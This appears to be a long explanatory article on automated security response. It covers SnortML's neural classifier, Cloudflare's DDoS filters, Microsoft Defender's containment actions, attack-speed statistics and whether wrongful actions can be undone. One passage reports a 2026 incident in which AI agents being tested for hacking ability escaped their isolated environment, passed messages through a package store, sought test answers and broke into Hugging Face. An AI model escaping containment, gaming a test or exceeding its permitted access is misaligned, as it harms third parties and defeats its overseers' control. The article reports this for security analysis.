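# Learned security systems that act without human review, and whether their errors can be undone

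## How security systems act on a learned verdict

Automated security response uses software to stop a suspected attack on a computer network without waiting for a person's approval. The software may block an internet address, cut a laptop off from the network, quarantine a file or suspend an employee's account. Engineers have built such software for decades, at first writing by hand the patterns that triggered each response. In many current products, the response is triggered by a *learned component*, a part of the system whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. This may be a classifier that sorts inputs into malicious and harmless, an anomaly detector that flags departures from normal activity, or a language model.

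Vendors usually defend letting security systems act without human review by saying that attacks move faster than people can review them and that an administrator can lift a wrong block. Products differ a good deal in what they do between observing something and acting on it, and how far either claim holds depends on those steps.

### Detection, prevention and the people who read the alerts

A firewall sits between two networks and allows or blocks traffic based on attributes such as its source, destination and application. An intrusion detection system inspects the traffic that the firewall lets through and raises an alert when it finds an attempt to exploit a software weakness. An intrusion prevention system does the same inspection but sits in the traffic's path, so it can also drop the offending data before it arrives. A mistake by a prevention system can therefore break somebody's connection,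 rather than just taking up an analyst's time with a false alert.

Endpoint protection runs on a network's laptops and servers (its "endpoints"). It monitors their programs, files and logins, and it can stop a program or close a machine's network connections. Larger organisations send the alerts from all these sources to a security operations centre, the team that investigates them. These teams tend to be overloaded. Stack Overflow's *When the Sensor Starts Thinking* (2026), a technical guide to machine learning in intrusion detection, cites a 2025 survey in which 82% of analysts in such teams worried about missing real threats because of the volume of alerts.

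A component's *verdict* is its output about an event, such as "malicious" with a score or confidence attached. A verdict that flags something harmless is a false positive. Cloudflare filters traffic for websites, and its support page *Override examples* lists the common causes as old applications, faulty client software and legitimate traffic with odd patterns. A verdict that passes an attack as harmless is a false negative, and the attack is then a *missed attack*.

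An *automatic action* is a change that a system makes to traffic, machines, files or accounts based on a verdict, without a person approving that case. An automatic action based on a false positive is a *wrongful action*. Many automatic actions are forms of *containment*, which limits an attacker's reach without removing the cause. For example, after a system suspends a stolen account, the thief still has the password. How often wrongful actions occur depends on the *base rate*, the share of events that really are attacks. This share is usually so small that even a detector that seldom errs can raise more false alarms than true ones.

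### One request, from arrival to log entry

The rule-writing guide for Snort, a free intrusion prevention system that Cisco also builds into its firewalls, includes a worked example of a request to a web page whose address ends in `foo=1' OR 2=2--`. The request is a crude SQL injection. Many websites insert what a visitor types into a database command written in a language called SQL. The apostrophe closes the text field early, `OR 2=2` adds a condition that is always true, and the two dashes make the database ignore the rest of the command. A carelessly built site may then return every record it holds.

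The system first needs telemetry, a running record of what is happening. In Snort, the HTTP inspector parses the request and passes on the text after the question mark in the URL. Software then turns that text into features, the numbers that a model takes as input. In many detectors, engineers choose the features, such as the number of requests per second from one IP address. Snort's example instead uses the raw text, converting each character to its byte value, a number from 0 to 255, and padding the row with zeros to a length of 1,024.

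The model computes a score from these numbers. This request scored 0.971977, where 1 means a certain attack. The network in the example had trained on two requests, a harmless one (`foo=1`) and an attack with 1=1 in place of 2=2, so it caught a variation absent from its training data, as the demonstration intended. But two examples, far fewer than a production model trains on, are too few to show whether the network had learned the structure of an injection or only the presence of an apostrophe.

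A threshold turns the score into a decision. Juniper, another maker of network equipment, gives an example in its configuration guide for a machine-learning antivirus feature. The administrator sets the threshold at 7, and the firewall blocks and logs every file with a verdict of 7 or above. A person chooses the threshold, rather than the model learning it in training. Lowering it stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate files.

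Written policy usually determines what happens above the threshold. The same verdict can lead to a log entry, an alert, a test that the visitor must pass, or a block. A component with the necessary authority must then carry out the action. A firewall can drop the packets, a program on the laptop can close its connections, and the server that keeps the list of accounts can disable one. If the organisation never installed that component, the action cannot happen. Microsoft, for example, lists its endpoint product as a requirement for containing a device automatically.

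The last step is to write a log entry. Snort logs the message "potential threat found in HTTP parameters via Neural Network Based Exploit Detection". Anyone who later wants to find and reverse a mistake has to start from records like this one.

### Where people stand

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) distinguishes three roles for people in such a system. A person may approve each action before it takes effect (*case-by-case review*), supervise with the power to veto, or be told about the action afterwards. What happens when nobody is watching, such as at night, depends on the role. Under case-by-case review, the system waits for approval. Under supervision with a veto, the action goes ahead because nobody objects. Where people are only told afterwards, the action goes ahead whether or not anyone is watching.

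The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these differences, so a buyer who hears it learns very little about whether anyone will look at a given case before the system acts. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) ranks systems from level 0, fully manual work, to level 4, full autonomy with minimal oversight. At level 2, the software proposes a response and waits for an analyst to approve anything critical. The paper applies the label "human-in-the-loop" to level 3, where software agents carry out defined tasks by themselves and involve analysts only in exceptional cases.

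Some products also cannot offer all three roles. A person needs time to veto an action, and some systems finish in less than a thousandth of a second. With those systems, people can influence an action only beforehand, through settings, or afterwards, through complaints and corrections.

### A neural network inside the firewall: SnortML

SnortML, the engine that scored the request above, is that quick. Brandon Stultz of Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, announced it in March 2024. Until then Snort had relied on signatures, rules that people write to match a known attack. Cisco's white paper *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* (2024) explains that a signature that fits a known attack tightly rarely matches legitimate traffic but misses even modest variations, while a looser one catches the variations along with harmless requests. Signature writers often choose the tight version because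 they fear false positives. A new variant then gets through until somebody captures it, then writes, tests and ships a rule, which Stack Overflow estimates can take days or weeks.

*Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine* (Stultz, 2024) describes SnortML as an engine that loads trained models and an inspector that receives data Snort has already parsed, passes it to a model and acts on the result. The data are the query in the web address and, optionally, the body of a submitted form. The model returns the probability that the data contain an exploit. Snort can raise an alert based on that probability, and an administrator can configure the alert to block the traffic.

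The example network in the Snort guide shows how such a model works. An embedding layer assigns each of the 256 possible byte values a list of 32 numbers, which training adjusts to capture relationships between bytes. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network then processes the sequence one item at a time, carrying forward a summary of what came before. Order matters for detecting an injection because an apostrophe followed by "OR" means something different from the same characters scattered through a surname and a street address. A final layer reduces the result to one number between 0 and 1. The network has 11,345 adjustable values, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI, and its small size suits the job. Cisco measured about 350 microseconds per verdict on a 4.7 GHz processor. According to Stack Overflow, even that delay is noticeable, because a busy firewall may have only a few hundred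 microseconds to a few milliseconds for each packet.

In Snort, only the classifier is learned. Ordinary code parses the traffic, and the signature engine runs alongside the classifier. Either can raise an alert without the other. The decision to block is a fixed setting. According to Cisco's current administrator's guide, *SnortML*, the rule for the classifier's verdicts is on by default only in the Maximum Detection policy. Under other policies, an administrator has to find the rule, change its action from "Disabled" to "Block" and deploy the change to the firewalls. From then on, Snort blocks every request that scores high enough, without human approval, and people learn of it from the event log.

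Talos trains the models and ships new ones in the same update packages as its signatures, so the setting can stay at "Block" for years while the model behind it changes. This makes it harder to say that the administrator approved the system's behaviour in advance.

Cisco's own tests give some idea of the error rate. The developers ran web queries from three mostly benign collections through the network, then 540 attacks from BreakingPoint, a commercial traffic generator.

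| Source of queries | Queries | False positives | Attacks caught | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa 1000 (most visited sites) | 14,148 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexa 5000 | 279,271 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Common Crawl (archive of public web pages) | 9,836,863 | 243 | 220 | 0 |
| BreakingPoint (generated attacks) | 540 | 0 | 539 | 1 |

Cisco summarises these results as accuracies of between 99.63% and 99.99%, but the raw counts are more informative. In the Common Crawl run, the network wrongly flagged only about one benign query in 40,000, yet more than half of its alarms were false because attacks were so rare in that collection. The share of benign queries wrongly flagged also depended heavily on the traffic. It was about one in 270 for the Alexa 1000 sample and about one in 8,000 for the Alexa 5000 sample. The rate could be higher still for an organisation whose web applications use unusual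 queries.

Cisco points out that Snort already has a hand-written signature for every BreakingPoint attack. Catching 539 of 540 therefore shows that the network matches the signatures on known attacks, but not how well it detects unknown ones, which is its selling point. In September 2025 Cisco described a demonstration in which SnortML blocked an attack through the case-number field of a court-records application when no signature for that weakness was active. By then the company had extended the engine from SQL injection to two other types of web attack, cross-site scripting (planting a script that runs in another visitor's browser) and command injection. A single blocked exploit is too little evidence to estimate how often SnortML would stop attacks that have no signature.

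Stack Overflow lists further limits. The network scores each request separately, so if an attacker sends a probe, then a second request to find the weak field, then the exploit, it cannot connect the three, and each may look unremarkable. The network covers only web requests and scores only the first 1,024 bytes of a query. The alert includes the score and the offending text but does not show which characters raised the score, so an analyst who suspects a false positive has to guess at the cause. Nobody has published a test of how easily an attacker who knows about SnortML can reword an exploit until it scores below the threshold.

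For false positives, Cisco advises administrators either to run SnortML in alert-only mode from the start, so that errors never block live traffic, or to switch to that mode when an error turns up and report it to Cisco. The first option gives up automatic blocking altogether. The second prevents further wrongful blocks but does not recover requests the firewall has already dropped.

### Blocking or challenging: Cloudflare's graded response

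SnortML's rule applies the same action to every score above the threshold, whereas Cloudflare varies the action with the strength of the evidence. Cloudflare's servers sit between visitors and its customers' websites, and one of its services filters out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker uses many machines to flood a site until it can no longer serve real visitors.

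Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* describes the steps. The system analyses samples of traffic outside the path that the traffic takes, so the analysis never delays a visitor. The samples include packet fields such as source address and port, details of web requests such as the browser's identification, and the rate at which the customer's own server is returning errors. The system checks the samples against a set of rules for known attack tools, protocol violations, excessive traffic and similar signs. When traffic matches a rule, the system generates a signature (Cloudflare also calls it a fingerprint) from the properties that best distinguish that attack from other traffic. For example, if the attack comes from thousands of addresses, the signature leaves out the source address because it would be a poor way to identify the attack.

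The system then turns the signature into a temporary filter and places it wherever on the network it can stop the flood most efficiently. Cloudflare reports that detection and filtering together take up to three seconds on average for the main rule sets. The filter expires shortly after traffic stops matching it, which helps keep forgotten blocks from staying in place. But if the filter catches legitimate traffic by mistake, it won't expire as long as that traffic keeps coming.

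Cloudflare sets each rule's default action according to how confident it is that matching traffic belongs to an attack. According to its override guide, high-confidence rules lead to strict actions such as a block, while low-confidence rules lead to milder ones, such as closing the connection or issuing a challenge, a test meant to tell people from automated programs. A challenge delays a real visitor by a few seconds, while a block shuts the visitor out. If the action is too weak, some of the attack gets through, which Cloudflare calls incomplete mitigation, and the customer has to change the action to a block by hand. Cloudflare recommends challenges for browsers and suggests blocking other suspicious traffic.

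Less of Cloudflare's system is learned than the word "autonomous" in its descriptions might suggest. Rules set the criteria and the default action. The system computes a new signature from each attack in progress rather than taking one from a trained model. Cloudflare's *FAQ* mentions machine-learning models in an answer about attacks on encrypted connections, as one input alongside traffic profiles, the health of the customer's server and threat intelligence. The design is still instructive for learned verdicts, since an engineer could tie a model's score to the same graduated actions.

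Customers cannot see the thresholds, which vary by rule, data centre and signature. Cloudflare argues that the numbers would be of little use to anyone. Customers can instead adjust the sensitivity of each rule. If a rule starts to block a company's own mobile app, someone at the company can find the rule in the traffic records and either lower its sensitivity or change its action to "Log". The change takes effect within one or two minutes of being saved. Finding the rule may well take longer, and someone first has to notice that the app has stopped working.

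Some customers can also pay to combine two overrides, one that blocks at low sensitivity and another that only logs at high sensitivity. They can then see in the logs what a stricter setting would have blocked. If the logging override comes first, it matches everything, so the blocking override never applies and those rules do not protect the site.

Cloudflare explained in an engineering post that its detection program runs on every server in its data centres. The program can deploy a filter without input from a central system, which is why it acts so quickly. The same software therefore also acts in a very large number of places at once. Similar reach made Cloudflare's November 2025 outage so widespread.

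### Containing machines and users: Microsoft's attack disruption

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption acts on employees' accounts and computers, rather than on a single request like a firewall rule or a pattern of traffic like a DDoS filter, so one error can stop a person from working. Microsoft introduced it in November 2022 as part of the product now called Defender XDR. XDR (extended detection and response) software gathers alerts from email, user accounts, endpoints and cloud applications in one place. Attack disruption mainly targets ransomware, in which intruders encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, especially attacks that a person directs step by step.

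According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender first correlates signals from many sources into a single incident, then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally contains or disables them. It acts on the whole incident rather than on any single alert.

Correlation relies largely on fixed rules. *GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes the system that correlates alerts in Defender XDR for hundreds of thousands of organisations. Each run compares the latest 35 minutes of alerts with those of the past 72 hours. The system links two alerts from the same organisation if they fall within a time limit and share one of 17 kinds of entity, such as a login session, a user account, a file's cryptographic hash or an internet address. The limit is 24 hours for a shared user account and 8 hours for a shared address. Microsoft's researchers chose these limits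 from experience and later tuned them on data. Further filters remove links that threat intelligence contradicts, or that would merge unrelated alerts into one enormous "black hole" incident.

The detectors that produce the alerts may be hand-written rules, other algorithms or trained models. Freitas and Gharib report that 99% of the correlations are accurate, based on customer feedback and expert investigations, but acknowledge that a false correlation can lead to unwarranted action against a harmless device or user. The method also does not consider whether the individual alerts are right, so a false alarm can become part of an incident if it shares, say, a user account with a genuine alert.

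Defender judges incidents and chooses targets using what Microsoft calls an ensemble of models: graph models, boosted decision trees (many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it), neural networks and small language models. Microsoft lists these models without saying which ones are used for which decisions, so an outsider cannot tell how much a given containment depends on a learned score and how much on a fixed condition.

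Microsoft publicly claims a confidence of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, which is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. At exactly 99%, one containment in 100 would hit something legitimate. The figure doesn't cover missed attacks, and without the total number of actions, nobody can use it to calculate how many people were wrongly locked out. Microsoft also sorts true positives from false ones partly by machine-learning outputs and correlation, the same kinds of evidence that trigger the action, though experts also take part.

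Microsoft starts new detectors in audit mode, where they run on real data and record the actions they would have taken. If a detector meets Microsoft's requirements, the company releases it in stages, and staff continue to review disruption activity and watch for anomalies. This sequence is sensible because an error in audit mode harms nobody. However, audit mode cannot measure everything, because the person a containment would have stopped has no reason to complain if it never took effect.

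The actions differ in severity. "Disable user" suspends an account in the organisation's directory, the central list of who may log in. When Microsoft introduced "contain user" in October 2023, it explained that the feature sends each protected machine a policy to enforce locally, leaving the directory unchanged. The machine can block the account's logins and its access to shared files, filter the remote commands that intruders use to spread, and end open sessions. Microsoft chose this design because an intruder who has taken over the directory servers can re-enable a disabled account.

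Defender used this feature during an attack on a medical research laboratory in August 2023. At about four on a Friday morning, intruders reset the password of a powerful administrator account from a machine that Defender did not cover. They scanned the network, logged in to a database server and tried to disable the security software there. Defender contained the account, and the other machines that supported the feature immediately denied it access to shared files. This gave the laboratory's analysts time to respond, which is all that containment is meant to do. They still had to end the intruders' sessions on two servers and disable the account in the directory, according to Microsoft's technical write-up, although the company's press announcement said they had not needed to act.

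In May 2026 Microsoft added a more drastic step in preview, which automatically isolates a whole computer. Defender could already "contain" a device, but containment relies on neighbouring machines to block communication with it, as *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* on the security blog trackr.live points out. Isolation takes effect on the suspect machine itself and closes nearly all its connections, except those that security staff need to investigate. It applies to ordinary workstations. It ends automatically after a set period, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reported, and staff can lift it earlier.

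Microsoft has published a timed log of one such isolation, at the direct-selling company QNET. At 09:23:20, two detection engines raised alerts within the same second, after a legitimate Windows tool had fetched and run malicious code. By 09:25:02, Defender had correlated the alerts, found no sign that the attacker was moving to other machines, and selected isolation. The response sequence started at 09:25:16, and by 09:25:28 the computer was off the network. Reaching the decision took 102 of the 128 seconds, and carrying it out took 12. Microsoft counts from the first alert, but the user had opened the malicious file earlier, between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had anywhere from a minute or two to most of an hour before that alert.

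Some newer systems can restrict an account before an attacker uses it. Microsoft Defender's predictive shielding, released in preview in November 2025, estimates where an attack in progress is likely to go next and restricts accounts whose passwords the attacker may have obtained. The verdict is a forecast, so Defender may restrict an account whose owner has done nothing unusual.

### Exclusions, defaults and the undo button

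Microsoft lets organisations exclude particular users, groups of devices or internet addresses from Defender's automated responses, but advises against it (*Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*). To opt out altogether, a customer has to open a support case and give a reason. Defender then continues to send alerts but takes no action.

Administrators can set a group of devices to a "semi" level of automation, and Microsoft describes the strictest form of this level as requiring approval for all remediation actions. But Microsoft states in its setup instructions that attack disruption runs without manual approval on "semi" groups too. Only the level called "no automated response" prevents it. A security manager could reasonably believe that the company had chosen to review each action, and learn otherwise when a machine is disconnected from the network.

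Microsoft promises that the customer's security team can undo every automatic action. The team selects the action in the incident or in the Action center, which lists past responses, and chooses to release the device or re-enable the user. Staff can also reverse several actions of the same type together, or restore a quarantined file on many devices in one step. Bulk reversal is useful because a single wrong verdict on a common file can remove it from every computer that holds a copy. The number of machines, users or services that one action or faulty verdict affects is the *scope* of the error.

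To undo an action, staff need to know that it is still in force. Defender's older list shows which actions the system took but not which still apply, so in April 2026 Microsoft began previewing a status column that marks each action as active or inactive. Some companies also run a script that regularly re-enables the accounts of all current employees, and Microsoft warns that such a script may restore an account that Defender has disabled during an attack.

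Releasing a user or device also takes time, because someone has to decide to do it. Microsoft tells customers to assess the risk and complete their investigation first, since an early release could let the attacker resume. A wrongly suspended employee therefore has to wait until the investigation ends. The wait may be longest in small firms. Defender for Business, the edition for small firms, has attack disruption on by default, and Microsoft requires the Security Administrator role for a release. Microsoft promotes the feature to these firms because they often lack security expertise, so if Defender isolates a machine on a Friday night, there may be nobody to release it until Monday, unless the time limit runs out first.

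## Why response time matters, and when human review is too slow

Supporters of letting a security system act before anyone has looked at the case argue that an attack does more damage the longer it runs, and that attackers often finish in less time than a competent person needs to review an alert. If both claims hold, an organisation that insists on case-by-case review loses most of the benefit of having detected the attack. In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020), researchers at the American non-profit MITRE, argue that some attacks move far too fast for a person to approve each response, and sometimes too fast even for a supervisor with a veto.

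### The decision window and the review time

The *decision window* is the time between the first usable sign of an attack and the point after which stopping it no longer prevents most of the harm. *Review time* runs from the same sign until a person's decision takes effect. It includes the wait before anyone opens the alert, the investigation, and the time to carry out the decision. Case-by-case review is fast enough if review time is shorter than the decision window.

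How much harm a late response allows depends on how the harm builds up. Ransomware encrypts files one after another, so stopping it halfway saves the remaining files. With data theft, cutting off the thief even a minute after the copying has finished still leaves them with the data. A flood of traffic does most of its harm while it lasts, so blocking it afterwards is useless.

Defenders can recognise an attack quickly and still fail to stop it in time. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute give the example of HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to disable Ukrainian computers on the eve of its invasion in February 2022. Engineers analysed the program and issued signatures for detecting it within hours, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine a month later.

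Good figures for review time are scarce. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells automated security operations, reported that organisations contain threats within 4 minutes using automation, compared with 16 hours by hand. Its announcement describes the 16 hours as a maximum in one place and an average in another. A year earlier, ReliaQuest reported a manual figure of 6.3 hours. Analysts are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so a change in the customers or cases probably explains part of the increase. The comparison with automation is also misleading if organisations automate their response to clear-cut threats and leave the harder ones to people.

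Human review could plausibly take several hours wherever nobody is on duty at night, but an analyst already at the screen might approve a prepared recommendation in a few minutes. Much of the delay may therefore come from waiting for somebody to look. An organisation can shorten that wait by hiring a night shift as well as by letting the system act without review.

### Floods and worms

DDoS floods leave the least time for human review. Cloudflare's report on the first half of 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026) stated that 90.6% of the network-level floods it stopped ended in under ten minutes, and that some record-breaking ones lasted only 35 seconds. In the third quarter, the share was 96% of 18.2 million floods, according to the company's next report. Cloudflare concludes that people cannot practically intervene, because the flood is over by the time an analyst sees the alert.

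Cloudflare sells flood protection, and its figures describe floods that its filters were already blocking. Attackers may well give up early when a flood has no effect, so floods against unprotected sites could last longer. Even in Cloudflare's data, the remaining 4% amounts to about 730,000 floods of ten minutes or more in one quarter. The longest from the Mirai family of hijacked devices ran for 49.7 hours. A person would have had plenty of time to respond to that one, but an unprotected site would have been unreachable in the meantime. Short floods can also cause connection failures and routing trouble that may take hours or days to clear.

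Human review was already too slow for some attacks in the early 2000s, when security engineers faced worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without anyone's help. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in roughly 14 hours, which left people some time to organise a defence. The Slammer worm of January 2003 left almost no time. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At that initial rate, a one-minute delay near the start let the infection grow more than a hundredfold.

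However, Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness six months before Slammer appeared, so administrators who had installed it didn't need to respond quickly.

### Ransomware

Once ransomware starts encrypting files, defenders often have only minutes to stop it. In a 2022 test, researchers at Splunk, which makes software for analysing logs, ran ten samples from each of ten ransomware families against about 100,000 files. They calculated the total encryption time from Windows logs that recorded when the ransomware finished with each file. According to Splunk's *Gone in 52 Seconds…and 42 Minutes*, the median time was 5 minutes 50 seconds for the LockBit family, 14 minutes 30 seconds for Ryuk and just under an hour for Conti. SecurityWeek reported an average of 43 minutes across all families.

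If a review ends 15 minutes after the first file is encrypted, four of the ten families, including LockBit and Ryuk, would already have finished. Conti, if it worked at a steady pace, would have encrypted about a quarter of the files, so stopping it then would still save most of them. Splunk's researchers caution that the worst damage may come much earlier, if a critical file is among the first encrypted.

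Encryption usually comes at the end of a longer intrusion. The security firm Huntress found that the average time between first access and ransomware deployment had risen from 17 to 20 hours, because gangs were moving more quietly and spending longer looking for data worth stealing. A defender whose detectors spot the intruder early in those 20 hours has far more time to decide how to respond than one who notices only when files start to change.

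Much of that time falls at night. In *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos reviewed 661 of its own cases from the year to October 2025 and found that 88% of ransomware attacks began outside business hours. Sophos counts about 70% of the week as nights and weekends, so attackers' preference for those times is weaker than it would seem from the 88% figure. Attacks at those times are still a problem for any firm with nobody on duty.

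### How quickly intruders spread

An intruder usually has to move from the first computer to more valuable ones before stealing or encrypting much. CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint protection, calls the time between first access and the first move onto another system *breakout time*. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes in 2025 and described this as 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began to leave the network within four minutes of first access.

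Breakout time, the time from the break-in until the intruder reaches another machine, can overstate or understate how long a defender has to decide. If the first alert comes late, the defender has less time than the breakout figure suggests. The defender may also have more time, because serious harm may not occur until hours after the intruder reaches another machine.

The average covers only what CrowdStrike calls eCrime, so it leaves out slow espionage by governments. It also excludes intrusions that defenders stopped on the first machine, because those have no breakout time. The cases come from CrowdStrike's own work, and the company has an interest in the conclusion. Its announcement of the figures also advertises its automated protection.

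CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes means that at most about one in eight of its cases took four hours or longer, since no breakout can take less than zero time. But the average doesn't show how many took less than ten minutes, which a manager would need to know before deciding whether analysts could keep up.

The available checks come from competitors that sell similar products. ReliaQuest measured the same interval in its own cases and found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of 4 minutes. The two companies' averages are close, but their fastest times are far apart, which is to be expected because each fastest time comes from a single case.

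Other firms time later events in an attack. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* draws on more than 750 major incidents and gives 72 minutes from first access to data theft in the "fastest cases". SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* says these were the fastest quarter, for which the figure was 285 minutes a year earlier. Sophos timed attempts to get into Active Directory, the Microsoft software that holds a network's list of accounts.

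| Source | What happens at the end of the interval | Time since first access |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Intruder reaches another machine | 29 minutes on average |
| ReliaQuest | Intruder reaches another machine | 34 minutes on average |
| Palo Alto Networks | Data theft | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter |
| Sophos | Attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours (median) |
| Huntress | Ransomware | 20 hours on average |
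| Sophos | Data theft | About 79 hours |

The gap between Palo Alto Networks' 72 minutes and Sophos' 79 hours is large, even considering that the shorter figure covers only the quickest cases. The customers also differ, with 84% of Sophos' cases coming from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Buyers who see only one of these figures could reach very different conclusions about how much time people have to respond, depending on which one they see.

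Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that when one criminal group breaks in and hands the access to another, it does so a median of 22 seconds after the break-in, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that the first group now often installs the other group's tools during the break-in itself. Defenders have therefore lost a pause they could once count on, but the 22 seconds don't measure how soon anyone did damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

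### Espionage

Spies tend to stay hidden for months. Kutscher gives a median *dwell time*, the time before an intruder is discovered, of 122 days for espionage. Across all of Mandiant's cases, the median rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities. One espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden for nearly 400 days in some networks. It runs on equipment such as VPN appliances, which can't support ordinary endpoint protection. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they no longer have the record of how it got in.

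If intruders have been present for 122 days, a review that takes another day adds less than 1% to their time inside. Isolating one machine in haste could backfire, because it warns them while they may still have access through others. A day's delay would matter if they were about to copy something important, but the length of the intrusion alone is no reason to skip review.

Booker and Musman worked out a case in which waiting is the best policy. In their model, an attacker tries to reach one of two target machines, each through an intermediate machine, while unreliable sensors report which machines the attacker controls. The defender earns 10 points for every turn in which both targets are safe and loses 800 if one falls. It also loses 30 points for resetting an intermediate machine and 50 for resetting the whole network. In this case, the sensors had a 10% false-positive rate and the attacker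 had a 90% chance of doing nothing on each turn, so the defender had time to wait for more readings before making an overt response. The case shows that an automated defender also needs the option to wait, but Booker and Musman describe the point values as somewhat arbitrary, so the model can't be used to decide how long a real organisation should wait.

### When the alarm comes too late

Faster response can only shorten the part of an attack that follows detection. In Sophos' cases, data theft occurred about 79 hours after the attack began and 1.9 hours before anyone detected the attack. If those figures describe a typical case, a system that responded instantly to detection would still have acted nearly two hours after the theft, although defenders had three days to detect the attack before the data was stolen. Palo Alto Networks similarly found that the evidence was often in the logs,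 but security teams had to piece it together from disconnected tools while the attack continued.

An incident in July 2026 shows how late detection can be. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Running as agents, the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a store of software packages within that environment. They then searched for answers to the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of parts of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about other activity, inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Even an automatic shutdown within a second of the alert would have come six days too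 late to prevent the compromise.

There had been earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that accept connections. Responders traced it to the same kind of test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. The company made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

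In June, people reviewed an alert in time and let the activity continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A rule that automatically stopped any run caught scanning the network might have done better than the staff did. It is unclear whether the rule would have prevented the July break-in, which involved a different flaw and later runs.

Response speed mattered more at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single server process to having administrative control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. This happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Automatically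 isolating the first affected machine might have prevented most of the damage. But 13 hours is also plenty of time for a person to review an alert and isolate a machine, if somebody sees the alert. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Fast action on weak evidence

Acting sooner helps only if the system acts against the right target, and the fastest intrusions can be among the hardest to recognise. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, as intruders used valid accounts and approved software. In ReliaQuest's annual threat report, *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, Feminella and Keyes (2026) found that intruders had high privileges from the outset in 47% of incidents, which let them skip some of the slower steps of an attack. A stolen administrator password therefore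 leaves less time to decide whether activity is malicious and makes that decision harder. The first minute of such an intrusion may consist of a login and a new remote session, both routine for an administrator.

A system that must act within 27 seconds has less evidence to use than one that can wait ten minutes. In the isolation at QNET, Microsoft's Defender spent most of its two minutes correlating alerts and reaching a decision. Skipping the correlation would have made the response faster but the verdict less reliable.

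Even vendors who promote speed make automatic action conditional on confidence. Feminella and Keyes recommend disabling users and isolating computers automatically "when high-confidence threats appear". Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because a hand-off to a more dangerous group may follow within seconds. This is reasonable advice for people deciding which alert to open first, but a system that isolated a computer after every routine alert would interrupt much legitimate work. Even among the serious incidents that Mandiant investigated, only 9% involved such a hand-off.

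CSET recommends concentrating autonomous defence where it has the most impact, and notes that some situations don't need it because speed is not the limiting factor. Speed is clearly the limiting factor in a traffic flood, and the volume of traffic is often good evidence of an attack. An unusual administrator login at three in the morning may leave just as little time to respond, but it is much weaker evidence of an attack. A person can't review that login within 27 seconds, but can decide in advance what the system may do about it and for how long.

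## What makes an error reversible

Lifting a wrong block restores the earlier setting, but some of the harm may remain. Suppose a system wrongly isolates a laptop at 11:50 and an administrator releases it at 12:10. The release restores the laptop's connection, but an owner who needed that connection to submit a bid by noon has still missed the deadline.

A *reversible error* is a wrongful action whose effects can be undone, along with the setting it changed, by someone with the authority to do so. The harm that remains afterward, such as the late bid, is the *residue*. Most wrongful actions leave some residue, so the practical question is how large it is likely to be and who bears it.

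### Three requirements for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a precise definition of reversibility for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to change files, databases and access rights. It lists three requirements for restoring something exactly. First, a complete record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. Third, nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

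A firewall that drops a web request usually fails the first requirement, because its log may record that the request arrived but not its full contents. Even a full copy would be little use an hour later, because the visitor's browser would no longer be waiting for an answer.

The second requirement is that the person trying to reverse the error has the authority to do so. To release an isolated computer in Defender, a person needs a role that includes "Active remediation actions" and access to that computer's device group, according to Microsoft's instructions for the release command. A technician on night duty without that role can see that the computer is isolated but can't release it.

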